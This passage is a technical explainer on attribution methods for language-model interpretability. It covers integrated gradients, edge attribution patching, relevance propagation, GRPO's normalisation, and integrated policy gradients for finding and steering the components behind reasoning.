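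In the second network, two components both equal $x$, and $F = y_1 y_2$. The output again rises by 1, and conductance and IG-inputs both give each component 1/2. If IG-activations moves one component at a time while the other stays at 1, each component scores 1 and the total is 2. The scores are still valid, because when one component moves alone, the integral equals $F(x) - F(x;\, do(y = y(x')))$, which is what activation patching measures. Moving components one at a time requires a separate set of runs for each, so *Sparse Feature Circuits* moves together everything that the model computes in parallel, such as all the features of one MLP block.

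| Version | What moves | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance | The input | $F(x) - F(x')$ for a full layer |
| IG-inputs | The input | No fixed total |
| IG-activations, one component | That component alone | No fixed total; each score is the component's patching effect |
| IG-activations, a whole block | The block's activations together | The effect of patching the whole block |

For IG-activations on the whole residual stream at one layer, the attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, because replacing the entire stream with its value at the reference point $x'$ reproduces the output $F(x')$.

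Early experiments didn't show that integration predicts the effects of interventions any better than a single gradient does. Dhamdhere and colleagues ablated filters (groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern anywhere in an image) in an image classifier, one at a time, for 100 photographs. The resulting drop in output had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with the gradient times the activation. They argue that this test favours the gradient because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. Conductance did better at picking filters that identify a class of images. A classifier that used only the five filters ranked highest by conductance was right 69% of the time, against 57% for the five ranked highest by the gradient times the activation.

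Shrikumar and colleagues ablated a tenth of the neurons in a layer of a handwritten-digit classifier and compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' attribution scores. In the second layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance and 255.3 for the gradient times the change in activation. To avoid saturation, they had scored the output before its final normalisation, so integration had little to correct.

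### Attribution patching as a first-order estimate

In the apples example, researchers would call the prompt with "buys 5 more" clean and the one with "buys 2 more" corrupted. Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching from the slope at the clean value:

$$m\big(x \mid do(h = h_{\text{corr}})\big) - m(x) \;\approx\; (h_{\text{corr}} - h_{\text{clean}})\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h}\bigg|_{h = h_{\text{clean}}}$$

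This approximation is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, and it would be exact if the output were linear in $h$. *SAGE* (2024) explains that it takes two forward passes to compute the activations and one backward pass to compute the gradients.

The estimate can be too large or too small. If the output falls steeply at first and then levels off as $h$ moves towards its corrupted value, the slope at the start exaggerates the effect. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found a curve of this shape for one outlying score. Overall, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and were about twice the true size. If the output is saturated at the clean value, the estimate is too small. For SAE features, *Sparse Feature Circuits* found the estimates generally good but sometimes too small, and integrating the gradient improved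 them significantly.

### Edge attribution patching, with and without integration

Most work of this kind on language models scores connections as well as components. Researchers treat every attention head and MLP block as a node, and draw an edge from one node to another if the first node's output forms part of the second's input. Because of the residual stream, each node has edges to all the later ones. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, has 32,491 edges. A circuit is a small set of edges that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task.

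Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the first-order estimate to every edge at once. Hanna and colleagues' version, EAP-IG, replaces the single gradient with an average. It runs as follows:

1. Write pairs of prompts with the same form but different answers. For subject-verb agreement, the clean prompt might be "The keys on the cabinet" and the corrupted one "The key on the cabinet".
2. Choose a metric that separates the answers, here the probability of verbs like "are" minus the probability of verbs like "is". The loss $L$ is the metric with its sign reversed.
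3. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every node $u$, written $z_u$ for the clean prompt and $z'_u$ for the corrupted one.
4. Blend the two prompts' word vectors, $e$ and $e'$, in $m$ steps. At each blend, compute the gradient of $L$ with respect to the input of every node $v$. Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$.
5. Score each edge by the total change in $u$'s output times the average gradient at $v$'s input:

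$$S(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\Big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\Big)$$

6. Build the circuit backwards from the output. At each step, add the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into a node already in the circuit. Absolute scores matter because an edge that hurts performance is also part of how the model behaves.
7. Run the model on the clean prompts with every edge outside the circuit set to its corrupted value. If $b$ and $b'$ are the full model's metric on clean and corrupted prompts and $c$ is the circuit's, the circuit's faithfulness is $(c - b')/(b - b')$.

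Plain EAP is the case $m = 1$, where the only gradient comes from the clean prompt. If the loss is flat there, an important edge gets a score near zero. When the loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, EAP gives every edge a score of exactly zero. Researchers like this loss because it suits any task, since it measures how far patching an edge moves the model's predictions from their normal values. On the clean prompt the predictions haven't moved, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. EAP-IG still gets useful gradients from the blended prompts.

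Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks with GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six, and the same held in two larger models. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, because EAP had scored an essential edge, from the word vectors to the first MLP block, too low. Neither method always matched real activation patching. On a task where the model must identify which of two people receives a gift, both levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from true patching scores soon passed 0.8.

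EAP-IG did better than EAP only on the 50 or so most important edges, which decide whether a small circuit works. Its errors were about as large as EAP's, and its ranking of all edges agreed less well with the true ranking. The integral itself may matter little, since averaging the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts worked about as well on every task except subject-verb agreement. The benefit seems to come from evaluating the gradient at more than one point.

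The ablation check in step 7 is therefore essential. For the gift task, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that included at least 90% of the nodes in a circuit other researchers had worked out by hand, and found that its faithfulness was zero.

### Relevance propagation

Another family of methods avoids the integral by changing the backward pass. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and divides it among the components of each layer. The shares in every layer must add up to the output being explained, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes. AttnLRP extends the method to transformers with special rules for attention. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a fast form of AttnLRP, which multiplies each input by a modified gradient from one backward pass.

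RelP (relevance patching) uses the same idea to estimate patching effects. It leaves the forward pass unchanged but treats the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step and one factor in the MLP's activation function as constants during the backward pass. The score is the change in the component times the resulting gradient.

One product of two varying quantities remains, because the MLPs in most recent models multiply two functions of their input. Suppose the product is $h = 3x \cdot 2x = 6x^2$. At $x = 1$ the gradient is 12, so the input times the gradient is 12, but $h$ is 6. RelP halves the gradient at every such product, which gives 6. Arora and colleagues prove that with this "half rule" and a reference point of zero, the input times the gradient is complete without integration. Because the attention weights are frozen, the scores leave out any effect that a component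 has by changing which words a head attends to.

*RelP* (2025) compared the method with attribution patching on eight models, the largest of them Qwen2 7B, and found that its scores tracked real activation patching more closely, especially for the residual stream and MLP outputs. Arora and colleagues then used it on single MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B for a subject-verb agreement task. They chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. About 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the behaviour, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. IG-activations took ten backward passes instead of one and needed more neurons to do the same, which Arora and colleagues attribute to noise in the integrated gradients of deep models.

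They also applied RelP to two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. For most of the 50 questions tested, scaling a single high-scoring neuron down or up could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

### A benchmark comparison

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests whether they can find circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks. One of its measures builds circuits of many sizes, plots their faithfulness against their size and takes the area between that curve and 1. A score of 0 means that the circuits behave just like the full model. Arora and colleagues added RelP to the results for Llama 3.1 (lower is better):

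| Method | Gift task | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science questions, easy | Science questions, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, moving the input | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG, moving activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

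On average, RelP only ties with plain EAP, which needs the least compute of the four methods, although Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best. Integration made the results worse on multiple choice and the hard science questions, whereas Hanna and colleagues found that it improved results in GPT-2 small. All four methods are close to perfect on the two simplest tasks, so those results don't show which method is better.

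The benchmark doesn't include conductance, the version of integrated gradients with the best theoretical case for use inside a network. Arora and colleagues regret that recent benchmarks leave it out. Adding it would take little compute, because it needs the same runs as IG-inputs and differs only in how it multiplies and adds the results.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) notes that this measure suits researchers who want to explain everything a model does on a task, including its mistakes. A second measure in the benchmark rewards circuits for performing well, which better suits finding components that help performance. Amplifying components to improve a model's reasoning is closer to the second aim.

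### Attention heads that appear after reasoning training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, used EAP-IG to find out what training for reasoning changes inside a model. Their main starting point was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which they compared with versions that had learned to reason in three ways:

- distillation (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model from the strawberry example);
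- supervised fine-tuning on a large set of worked maths problems;
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a response for doing better than others to the same problem.

They also studied 7B models and Qwen3-8B, which can switch its reasoning on and off, and repeated the training on a small Llama model.

To build a circuit, they took problems from the AIME, a hard American maths competition, and appended the opening of an answer. For a reasoning model, the clean text used an opening typical of that model, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", and the corrupted text used one typical of the original model, such as "To determine the". The loss was typically the KL divergence between the model's predictions on the clean text and on the blends. They used 100 interpolation steps, kept the 5,000 highest-scoring edges and then dropped the weaker of those. They called an attention head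 "emergent" if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the original's.

The original model's circuit had 56 attention heads. Distillation added 32 and supervised fine-tuning added 34, while GRPO added 19 or 20, depending on the training problems. Supervised fine-tuning added heads steadily, about half of them in the first 100 steps, and most stayed in the circuit. Under GRPO, heads entered and left the circuit, and the number of new ones rose and fell with the reward. Qwen3-8B's circuit contained many more heads with reasoning off than with it on.

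The choice of texts makes these heads hard to interpret. The clean and corrupted versions differ in how the answer opens, so an edge can score highly because it makes the model continue in one style rather than the other. Park and colleagues mention a similar warning from other researchers, who found that SAE features thought to represent reasoning may respond only to its typical wording.

To check whether the heads matter, they set 5 to 10 of them to zero and had the distilled models solve whole problems. The comparison groups were heads found only in the original model's circuit and heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two years of the AIME, on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and on the AMC, an easier maths competition:

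| Model | Heads set to zero | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| | Emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| | Original model only | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Distilled 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| | Emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| | Original model only | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
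| | TriviaQA | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

In the 1.5B model, removing the emergent heads lowered every score. But removing the original model's heads lowered the GPQA and AMC scores more, and removing the trivia heads broke the model. In the 7B model, removing the emergent heads raised three of the four scores. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so the drop from 30.0 to 26.6 amounts to one problem and the rise from 40.0 to 53.3 to four. These results don't show that the emergent heads are special to reasoning.

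Setting heads to zero is also a harsh test, so in a pilot on the 1.5B model, Park and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average instead. Doing this to five emergent heads lowered the AMC score from about 60 to about 50, and doing it to five of the original model's heads lowered it by about the same amount, so this gentler test showed no clear difference between the groups.

They also tried scaling the output of some heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B up and down, choosing those that had emerged after 100 steps of GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Multiplying the output by 1.3 lowered the AIME 2024 score from 13.3 to 3.3, and so did halving it. Both changes raised the MATH-500 score, which went from 56.0 to 60.2 with scaling up and to 63.0 with scaling down. An attribution score can't predict this pattern, because it assigns one number to each head, and accuracy moved the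 same way whether the heads were scaled up or down.

In Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off, setting the extra heads to zero raised the AIME 2024 score from 30.0 to 36.6 and lowered the AMC score from 67.4 to 61.4. With many attempts at each AIME problem, the unaltered model solved slightly more problems than the altered one.

### One output at a fixed position

Park and colleagues score a head by its effect on the model's predictions for a given text, but test it by the accuracy of complete responses, which may be thousands of tokens long. Every method above has this gap, because each differentiates a number that the model computes from a fixed text, such as the difference between two words' scores at the last position. Averaging over several positions doesn't close the gap, because the text is still fixed.

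In a rollout, raising an activation slightly might change the probability of a minus sign at token 40 from 0.31 to 0.32, but the sampled token is still either a minus sign or something else. The grade for the finished text is 1 or 0, and no gradient leads from it back through the sampling step to the activation. But the probabilities of the sampled tokens vary smoothly with the activation, and so does the average grade over all the responses the model might write.

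## Policy gradients: tracing an outcome back through sampled text

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, can't pass through a sampled token or a right-or-wrong grade, which Li and colleagues describe as non-differentiable. Policy gradients avoid both obstacles by differentiating the average outcome instead. For a given text, the grade is constant and only the probability that the model writes it changes with the model. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the gradient therefore acts only on the probability of the sequence.

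### The score-function identity

Let $V(\theta)$ be the average outcome signal for a prompt $x$:

$$V(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)\, J(\tau)$$

Differentiating this gives a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute. Sampling can't estimate it either until it has the form of an average over rollouts. Multiplying and dividing each term by the text's probability puts it in that form, because $\nabla \pi / \pi = \nabla \log \pi$:

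$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta V(\theta) &= \sum_\tau J(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x) \\
&= \sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)\, J(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[J(\tau) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

The last line holds because a rollout's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. Statisticians call $\nabla \log \pi$ the score function, which is unrelated to attribution scores. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) trace the identity to Williams's 1992 REINFORCE algorithm.

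To estimate a policy gradient, a researcher samples rollouts and grades each one. Ordinary backpropagation gives the gradient of each rollout's log-probability, with the text held fixed. The researcher multiplies each gradient by that rollout's grade and averages the products. The estimate is correct on average, however few rollouts there are.

Stanford's *Policy Gradients* derives the general version of the identity, in which an environment responds to each action. The environment's behaviour drops out of the gradient because it doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the identity also covers a model that calls a search engine halfway through its reasoning.

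### From weights to activations

In this derivation, $\theta$ can be any number, not just a weight, as long as it affects the token probabilities smoothly and affects the outcome signal only through the text.

The model computes a new value for an activation at every token, but the variable we differentiate with respect to has to stay the same throughout the rollout. One choice is an offset added to the component at every position. The gradient with respect to a vector of offsets is the direction in which the average outcome rises fastest, so it can also be used directly as a steering vector.

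Another choice is a gate $g$ that fades the component between its normal value $h_k$ at position $k$ and a replacement value $h'_k$:

$$\tilde h_k = g\,h_k + (1 - g)\,h'_k$$

At $g = 1$ the model runs normally, and at $g = 0$ the component takes its replacement value everywhere. For a gate on one component, the derivative at $g = 1$ is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial g} = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[J(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k}(h_k - h'_k)\,\frac{\partial \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial h_k}\Big]$$

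where $k$ runs over the positions in $s_t$, since attention lets a token draw on everything before it. The expression inside the brackets is attribution patching applied to the log-probability of each sampled token, with the rollout's outcome as a multiplier.

There are two exceptions. If the outcome signal depends directly on the gate, for example because it measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original's, the product rule adds a term, $\mathbb{E}_\tau[\partial J/\partial g]$. The identity also requires sampling. Under greedy decoding, the response stays the same as the gate changes, except at the points where it switches to a different one, so the slope is zero nearly everywhere.

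### A one-token example

Suppose the response is a single token, and the model gives the correct token a probability of $p = 0.1$. A logit is the score a model assigns to a token before converting the scores to probabilities. Raising the correct token's logit by a small amount raises $p$ by $p(1-p) = 0.09$ times that amount, so the true gradient is 0.09.

The score function for this logit is $1 - p = 0.9$ if the model samples the correct token and $-p = -0.1$ if it samples any other. With a grade of 1 or 0, a single rollout therefore gives an estimate of either 0.9 or 0:

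| Sampled token | Probability | Estimate from the raw grade | Estimate after subtracting 0.1 from the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.1 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Any other | 0.9 | 0 × (−0.1) = 0 | (−0.1) × (−0.1) = 0.01 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.27 | 0.24 |

The estimate from a single rollout is correct on average, but its standard deviation is three times the true value. Reducing the standard error to 0.03, a third of the true value, takes 81 rollouts. With only 8, there is a 43% chance that none is correct and the estimate is exactly zero.

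The last column shows the advantage, which is the grade minus the average reward, here 0.1. It measures how much better than usual the rollout did. A wrong token now provides some information too, because the update can lower its probability when the rollout does worse than usual. The number of rollouts needed falls from 81 to 64.

Subtracting a constant $b$ doesn't bias the estimate, because the score function averages to zero:

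$$\mathbb{E}_\tau[b\,\nabla \log \pi(\tau)] = b \sum_\tau \nabla \pi(\tau) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

*SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves the same for each token separately, even when the number subtracted depends on the text so far.

The gradient estimate is much noisier for long responses. In a 500-token version of the example, only one token affects the grade, and at every position the component raises the logit of a token that has probability 0.1. The true gradient is still 0.09, but the other 499 tokens each add a random 0.9 or −0.1 to the sum of scores, and the grade multiplies the whole sum. With the average reward subtracted, the standard deviation of the estimate rises from 0.24 to about 2.0. Reaching a standard error of 0.03 now takes about 4,600 rollouts.

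In a long response, subtracting the average reward cuts the variance by a fraction of roughly $p$. The reduction is small when the model is usually wrong, as here, but about 90% when the model is right nine times out of ten.

Most of the noise comes from crediting all 500 tokens for an outcome that only one of them affected. If a researcher knew the chance of success after every token, each token's weight could be the change in that chance, which Zhao and colleagues call its local contribution. In the example, the 499 irrelevant tokens would get a weight of zero, and 64 rollouts would be enough again. But measuring these chances requires generating many continuations from every point in the response. SAEPO, a training method, uses a substitute that takes less compute, comparing each token's SAE features with those in correct and incorrect rollouts of the same question. Adding it to ordinary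 training raised a small Qwen model's average over six maths benchmarks from 35.6% to 38.7%. This is evidence that the token weights help training, but the experiment didn't test them for attribution.

### GRPO and what it measures

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training method behind some of the models that Park and colleagues studied, estimates the advantage from a group of rollouts for the same question. If their outcome signals $r_1, \dots, r_G$ have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, rollout $i$ gets

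$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

and every token in the rollout gets this same value. With right-or-wrong grades and a share $\hat p$ of correct rollouts, *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that a correct rollout gets $\sqrt{(1-\hat p)/\hat p}$ and a wrong one gets $-\sqrt{\hat p/(1-\hat p)}$. If 2 of 8 rollouts are correct, those two get 1.73 each and the other six get −0.58 each. If all 8 get the same grade, they all get zero, so a question that the model always fails has no effect on the result.

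Dividing by $\sigma$ looks like harmless rescaling, but it changes which quantity the gradient belongs to. For one question with success probability $p$, the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong grade is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With a large group, the expected gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big[2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big]$$

Davis and Recht derived this in October 2025, and Yao, Wang and colleagues use it in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) to argue that the normalisation is part of the objective. Accuracy is the average of $p$ over questions, whereas GRPO follows the gradient of the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, which gives more weight to a small change in $p$ when $p$ is near 0 or 1.

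Davis and Recht also give the exact formula for small groups and show that averaging the gradient over only the correct rollouts approximately follows the gradient of $\log p$. The table shows how much weight each method gives a small change in $p$ on one question. The column for groups of 8 uses their formula and omits the small constant that programmers usually add to $\sigma$.

| $p$ | Accuracy | GRPO, large groups | GRPO, groups of 8 | Correct rollouts only, large groups |
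|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 2.6 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

Depending on group size, these weights can reverse the sign of an attribution score. Suppose that turning up a component raises the success rate from 1.0% to 1.1% on one question and lowers it from 50.0% to 49.7% on another, so average accuracy falls. With large groups, the weighted changes are about +0.010 and −0.006, so the component appears to help. With groups of 8, they are about +0.003 and −0.006, so it appears to hurt.

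Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these quantities to plain accuracy. They also argue that the choice may matter little in training, since a sufficiently flexible model maximises all of them by always being right. That argument doesn't apply to attribution, which keeps the weights fixed and measures slopes at the model's current success rates. For a single question, the choice only multiplies every component's score by the same factor. For a set of questions, someone interested in accuracy can subtract the group mean and skip the division. With groups of 8, every score is then 7/8 of its true size on average, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

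The original GRPO objective also averages over a response's tokens, whereas the policy gradient sums over them. This rewards short correct responses more than long ones and penalizes long wrong responses less than short ones. Anyone studying which components control the length of reasoning would want to remove this bias.

### A proposal to combine policy gradients with EAP-IG

*Circuit discovery through chain of thought using policy gradients*, a post by Adrià Garriga-Alonso on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, describes a way to find circuits for whole chains of reasoning. It appeared between May 2025 and early February 2026, before Li and colleagues' integrated policy gradient paper or at about the same time.

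The post starts from EAP-IG, which scores the connections in a network on a fixed text by blending a clean and a corrupted prompt. The proposal puts a gate on every connection, with 1 meaning its clean value and 0 its corrupted value, and then works as follows:

1. Set all the gates to the same value $\alpha$, which gives a partly corrupted model.
2. Sample a rollout from that model. After each new token, make a corrupted version of the token, run the network on both texts, blend the activations and sample the next token from the result.
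3. Grade the rollout, and use the score-function identity to estimate the gradient of the average outcome with respect to every gate.
4. Repeat for evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and average the gradients.

The gates could also act on neurons, attention heads or SAE features. Separate gates for different points in the response would show when a component matters.

In principle, this method has the completeness property. The grade of one rollout isn't differentiable, but the average outcome is an ordinary smooth function of the gates, so the fundamental theorem of calculus applies to it:

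$$\sum_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial V}{\partial g_j}\bigg|_{g = (\alpha, \dots, \alpha)} d\alpha = V(1, \dots, 1) - V(0, \dots, 0)$$

The scores add up to the normal model's average outcome minus that of the fully corrupted model. This depends on sampling new rollouts at every value of $\alpha$. Reusing the normal model's rollouts would require correcting for how much more or less likely each one is at the new $\alpha$, and these corrections can be very large. If a change to the gates raises the probability of every token by 1%, a 500-token response becomes about 145 times as likely.

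Garriga-Alonso hadn't implemented the method when the post went up. vLLM, a fast open-source program for sampling text, couldn't blend activations, and the Hugging Face alternative slowed quadratically with response length.

Some difficulties go beyond software. In EAP-IG a person writes the corrupted prompt in advance, but here the program has to corrupt each token as the model produces it, and it's unclear what the corrupted version of "so" or "therefore" should be. Replacing activations with zero or an average would avoid this problem. The partly corrupted model may also fail nearly every question over much of the path. If it succeeds 1% of the time, 92% of batches of 8 rollouts will contain no correct answer, and right-or-wrong grades give no gradient for those batches.

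The post also allows outcome signals that depend on the partly corrupted model's own predictions, but its gradient formula omits the extra term needed for such signals. For a right-or-wrong grade, that term is zero and the formula is correct.

### Are long rollouts too chaotic?

A commenter on the post was fairly persuaded that the method might work but worried about butterfly effects. A tiny change early in a long chain of reasoning can alter everything after it, so a gradient might be a poor guide to what an intervention would do.

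Individual rollouts can diverge wildly while the share of correct answers stays easy to estimate by sampling more of them. The reply therefore went too far in claiming that a chaotic system leaves no good way to estimate the average outcome. The more serious worry is that the average outcome may curve so sharply as the gate moves that its slope at one point poorly predicts the effect of a larger change. Averaging the slope along the path addresses this, provided the points are close enough together.

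Zhao and colleagues tested how sensitive the outcome is to a single reasoning step. They took rollouts from Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths problems and had a larger model change one step in each, for example turning 8 × 3 = 24 into 8 × 3 = 25. They cut each rollout off right after the edit and sampled 32 continuations from both the original and the edited version. Across 304 such errors, the average success rate fell from 74% to 17%, and it fell in 95% of cases. Correcting an existing error in 120 other rollouts raised the average from 15% to 32% but lowered the success rate in 23% of cases. A single step can matter a great deal, but its effect is regular enough to predict, at least for errors. The result only partly answers the commenter, because these were edits to the text, whereas a small change in an activation shifts the odds of many tokens at once.

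The reply also suggested that the true effects of neurons may be well behaved while the estimates of them are erratic. Policy gradients are less prone to this problem than the reparameterisation trick, which differentiates through the sampled values when those are continuous. In that method, sensitivities multiply from step to step and can grow exponentially. A policy gradient adds one term per token, so its variance grows roughly in proportion to the length of the response.

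Even so, according to the reply, it might be better to switch a neuron on and off and compare many rollouts. In the 500-token example, raising the logit by a full unit takes the success rate from 10% to 23%, and measuring that difference to within a third of its size takes about 140 rollouts with the change and 140 without it. The policy gradient needed about 4,600 rollouts for the same relative precision, but those rollouts serve every component at once. Comparing rollouts directly for all 1,536 coordinates of one layer would take more than 210,000. Direct comparison is therefore better for checking a few components that a gradient has already singled out.

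## Integrated policy gradient, step by step

Integrated policy gradient is a way to shortlist components for direct testing. It scores every coordinate of a layer from a single set of rollouts, using policy gradients taken at several points between a reference point and the layer's actual output. Li and colleagues posted the method in February 2026 as *Interpreting and Controlling LLM Reasoning through Integrated Policy Gradient*, and have since revised and renamed the paper.

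### Sampling and grading

The method starts with a set of $M$ questions, for example from GSM8K, and Li and colleagues tried sets of 1 to 500. The model writes a group of $N$ rollouts (3 or 5) for each question. Li and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.6, which sharpens the model's probabilities, and a top-p of 0.8, which limits each choice to the most probable tokens that together make up 80% of the probability. They cap responses at 512, 2,048 or 8,192 tokens. The lowest cap would cut off many of the Qwen model's answers on MATH-500, which average about 550 tokens, and a response with no final answer counts as wrong.

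Each finished rollout then gets an outcome signal, which can be almost any number:

| Behaviour | Outcome signal $J(\tau)$ |
|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 if the final answer matches the known one, otherwise 0 |
| Quality of the solution | The score from a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B |
| Length | An increasing function of the token count, such as a quadratic |
| Reflection | The number of words and phrases such as "wait", "but" and "double check" |
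| Safety | 1 for a harmless response, otherwise 0 |

For accuracy, the main experiments use the reward model and not the right-or-wrong grade.

GRPO's normalisation turns the grades into advantages. If one rollout in a group of three is correct, it gets an advantage of 1.41 and the other two get −0.71 each. A group contributes nothing if all its rollouts get the same grade, which is common when grades are only right or wrong. At an average success rate of 82%, roughly that of the Qwen model on GSM8K, this would happen in at least 56% of groups of three.

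A reward model rarely gives two rollouts exactly the same score, so those questions count again. But normalisation magnifies trivial differences. Rewards of 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 become advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do rewards of 0, 5 and 10.

### From advantages to scores

Next, the method takes the residual stream after one layer. Let $h_t$ be its value at the position where the model predicts token $a_t$, and $h'_t$ the reference point, which is zero in the main experiments. For ten values of $\alpha$, from 0.1 to 1, the method replaces $h_t$ with $h'_t + \alpha(h_t - h'_t)$ and runs the remaining layers. It then computes the gradient of the log-probability of the token that the rollout contains at that point. The score of coordinate $i$ on question $x$ is

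$$\mathrm{IPG}(i;x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} A^{(n)} \sum_{t=1}^{T_n} \big(h^{(n)}_{t,i} - h'_{t,i}\big)\,\frac{1}{q}\sum_{k=1}^{q} \frac{\partial}{\partial h_{t,i}} \log \pi_\theta\Big(a^{(n)}_t \,\Big|\, s^{(n)}_t;\; h'_t + \tfrac{k}{q}\big(h^{(n)}_t - h'_t\big)\Big)$$

where $q = 10$ and $n$ runs over the rollouts in the group. In Li and colleagues' own formula, the factor $h_{t,i} - h'_{t,i}$ stands outside the average over rollouts. It has to go inside, because every rollout has its own activations and token 40 of one has nothing to do with token 40 of another.

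Suppose a coordinate equals 2 at some token, and its gradient averages 0.03 over the ten points. Before weighting, it contributes 2 × 0.03 = 0.06 to the rise in that token's log-probability as the whole layer goes from zero to normal. This adds 0.085 to the sum in a correct rollout with an advantage of 1.41, and subtracts 0.043 in a wrong one with an advantage of −0.71. If the coordinate contributes the same total to all three rollouts, the three weighted terms cancel. A high score means that the better rollouts depended on the coordinate more than the worse ones.

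The last step averages the scores over the questions and takes the highest:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{d=1}^{M}\mathrm{IPG}\big(i;x^{(d)}\big)$$

The ranking uses the signed score, whereas EAP-IG uses the absolute value. The ranking therefore leaves out coordinates with strongly negative scores, even though turning them down might improve the answers.

### Steering with the selected components

To steer the model, Li and colleagues multiply each selected coordinate by a factor $\gamma$ at every token of a new response. They amplify the coordinates with a factor above 1 and suppress them with a factor of 0. In several of their examples, they multiply the top 5% of coordinates, about 77 of the Qwen model's 1,536, by 1.1. With a zero reference point, scoring scales the coordinates by $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and steering scales the selected ones further, to 1.1. The score includes no gradients from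 between 1 and 1.1.

The interventions cover layers 20–26 of the Qwen model and 22–28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the experiments described in detail usually involve one layer each. The number of layers matters because scaling the same coordinate by 1.1 after each of seven layers would multiply the part of its value that passes through all seven by $1.1^7$, or about 1.95.

Li and colleagues apply the same factor to every selected component, which they list as a limitation. They also score components on sampled responses but run most of their evaluations with greedy decoding.

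The SAE variant scores and scales features $f$ instead of coordinates. With $\epsilon$ for the autoencoder's leftover error, the residual-stream vector is

$$z = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \epsilon$$

Here $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a constant vector, and column $i$ of the matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction $d_i$ of feature $i$. Scaling the features in the selected set $P$ and adding $\epsilon$ back gives

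$$\tilde z = z + (\gamma - 1)\sum_{i \in P} f_i\, d_i$$

The constant and the error cancel. In one example, Li and colleagues multiply one feature in layer 20 by 1.8, which adds 0.8 times its normal contribution.

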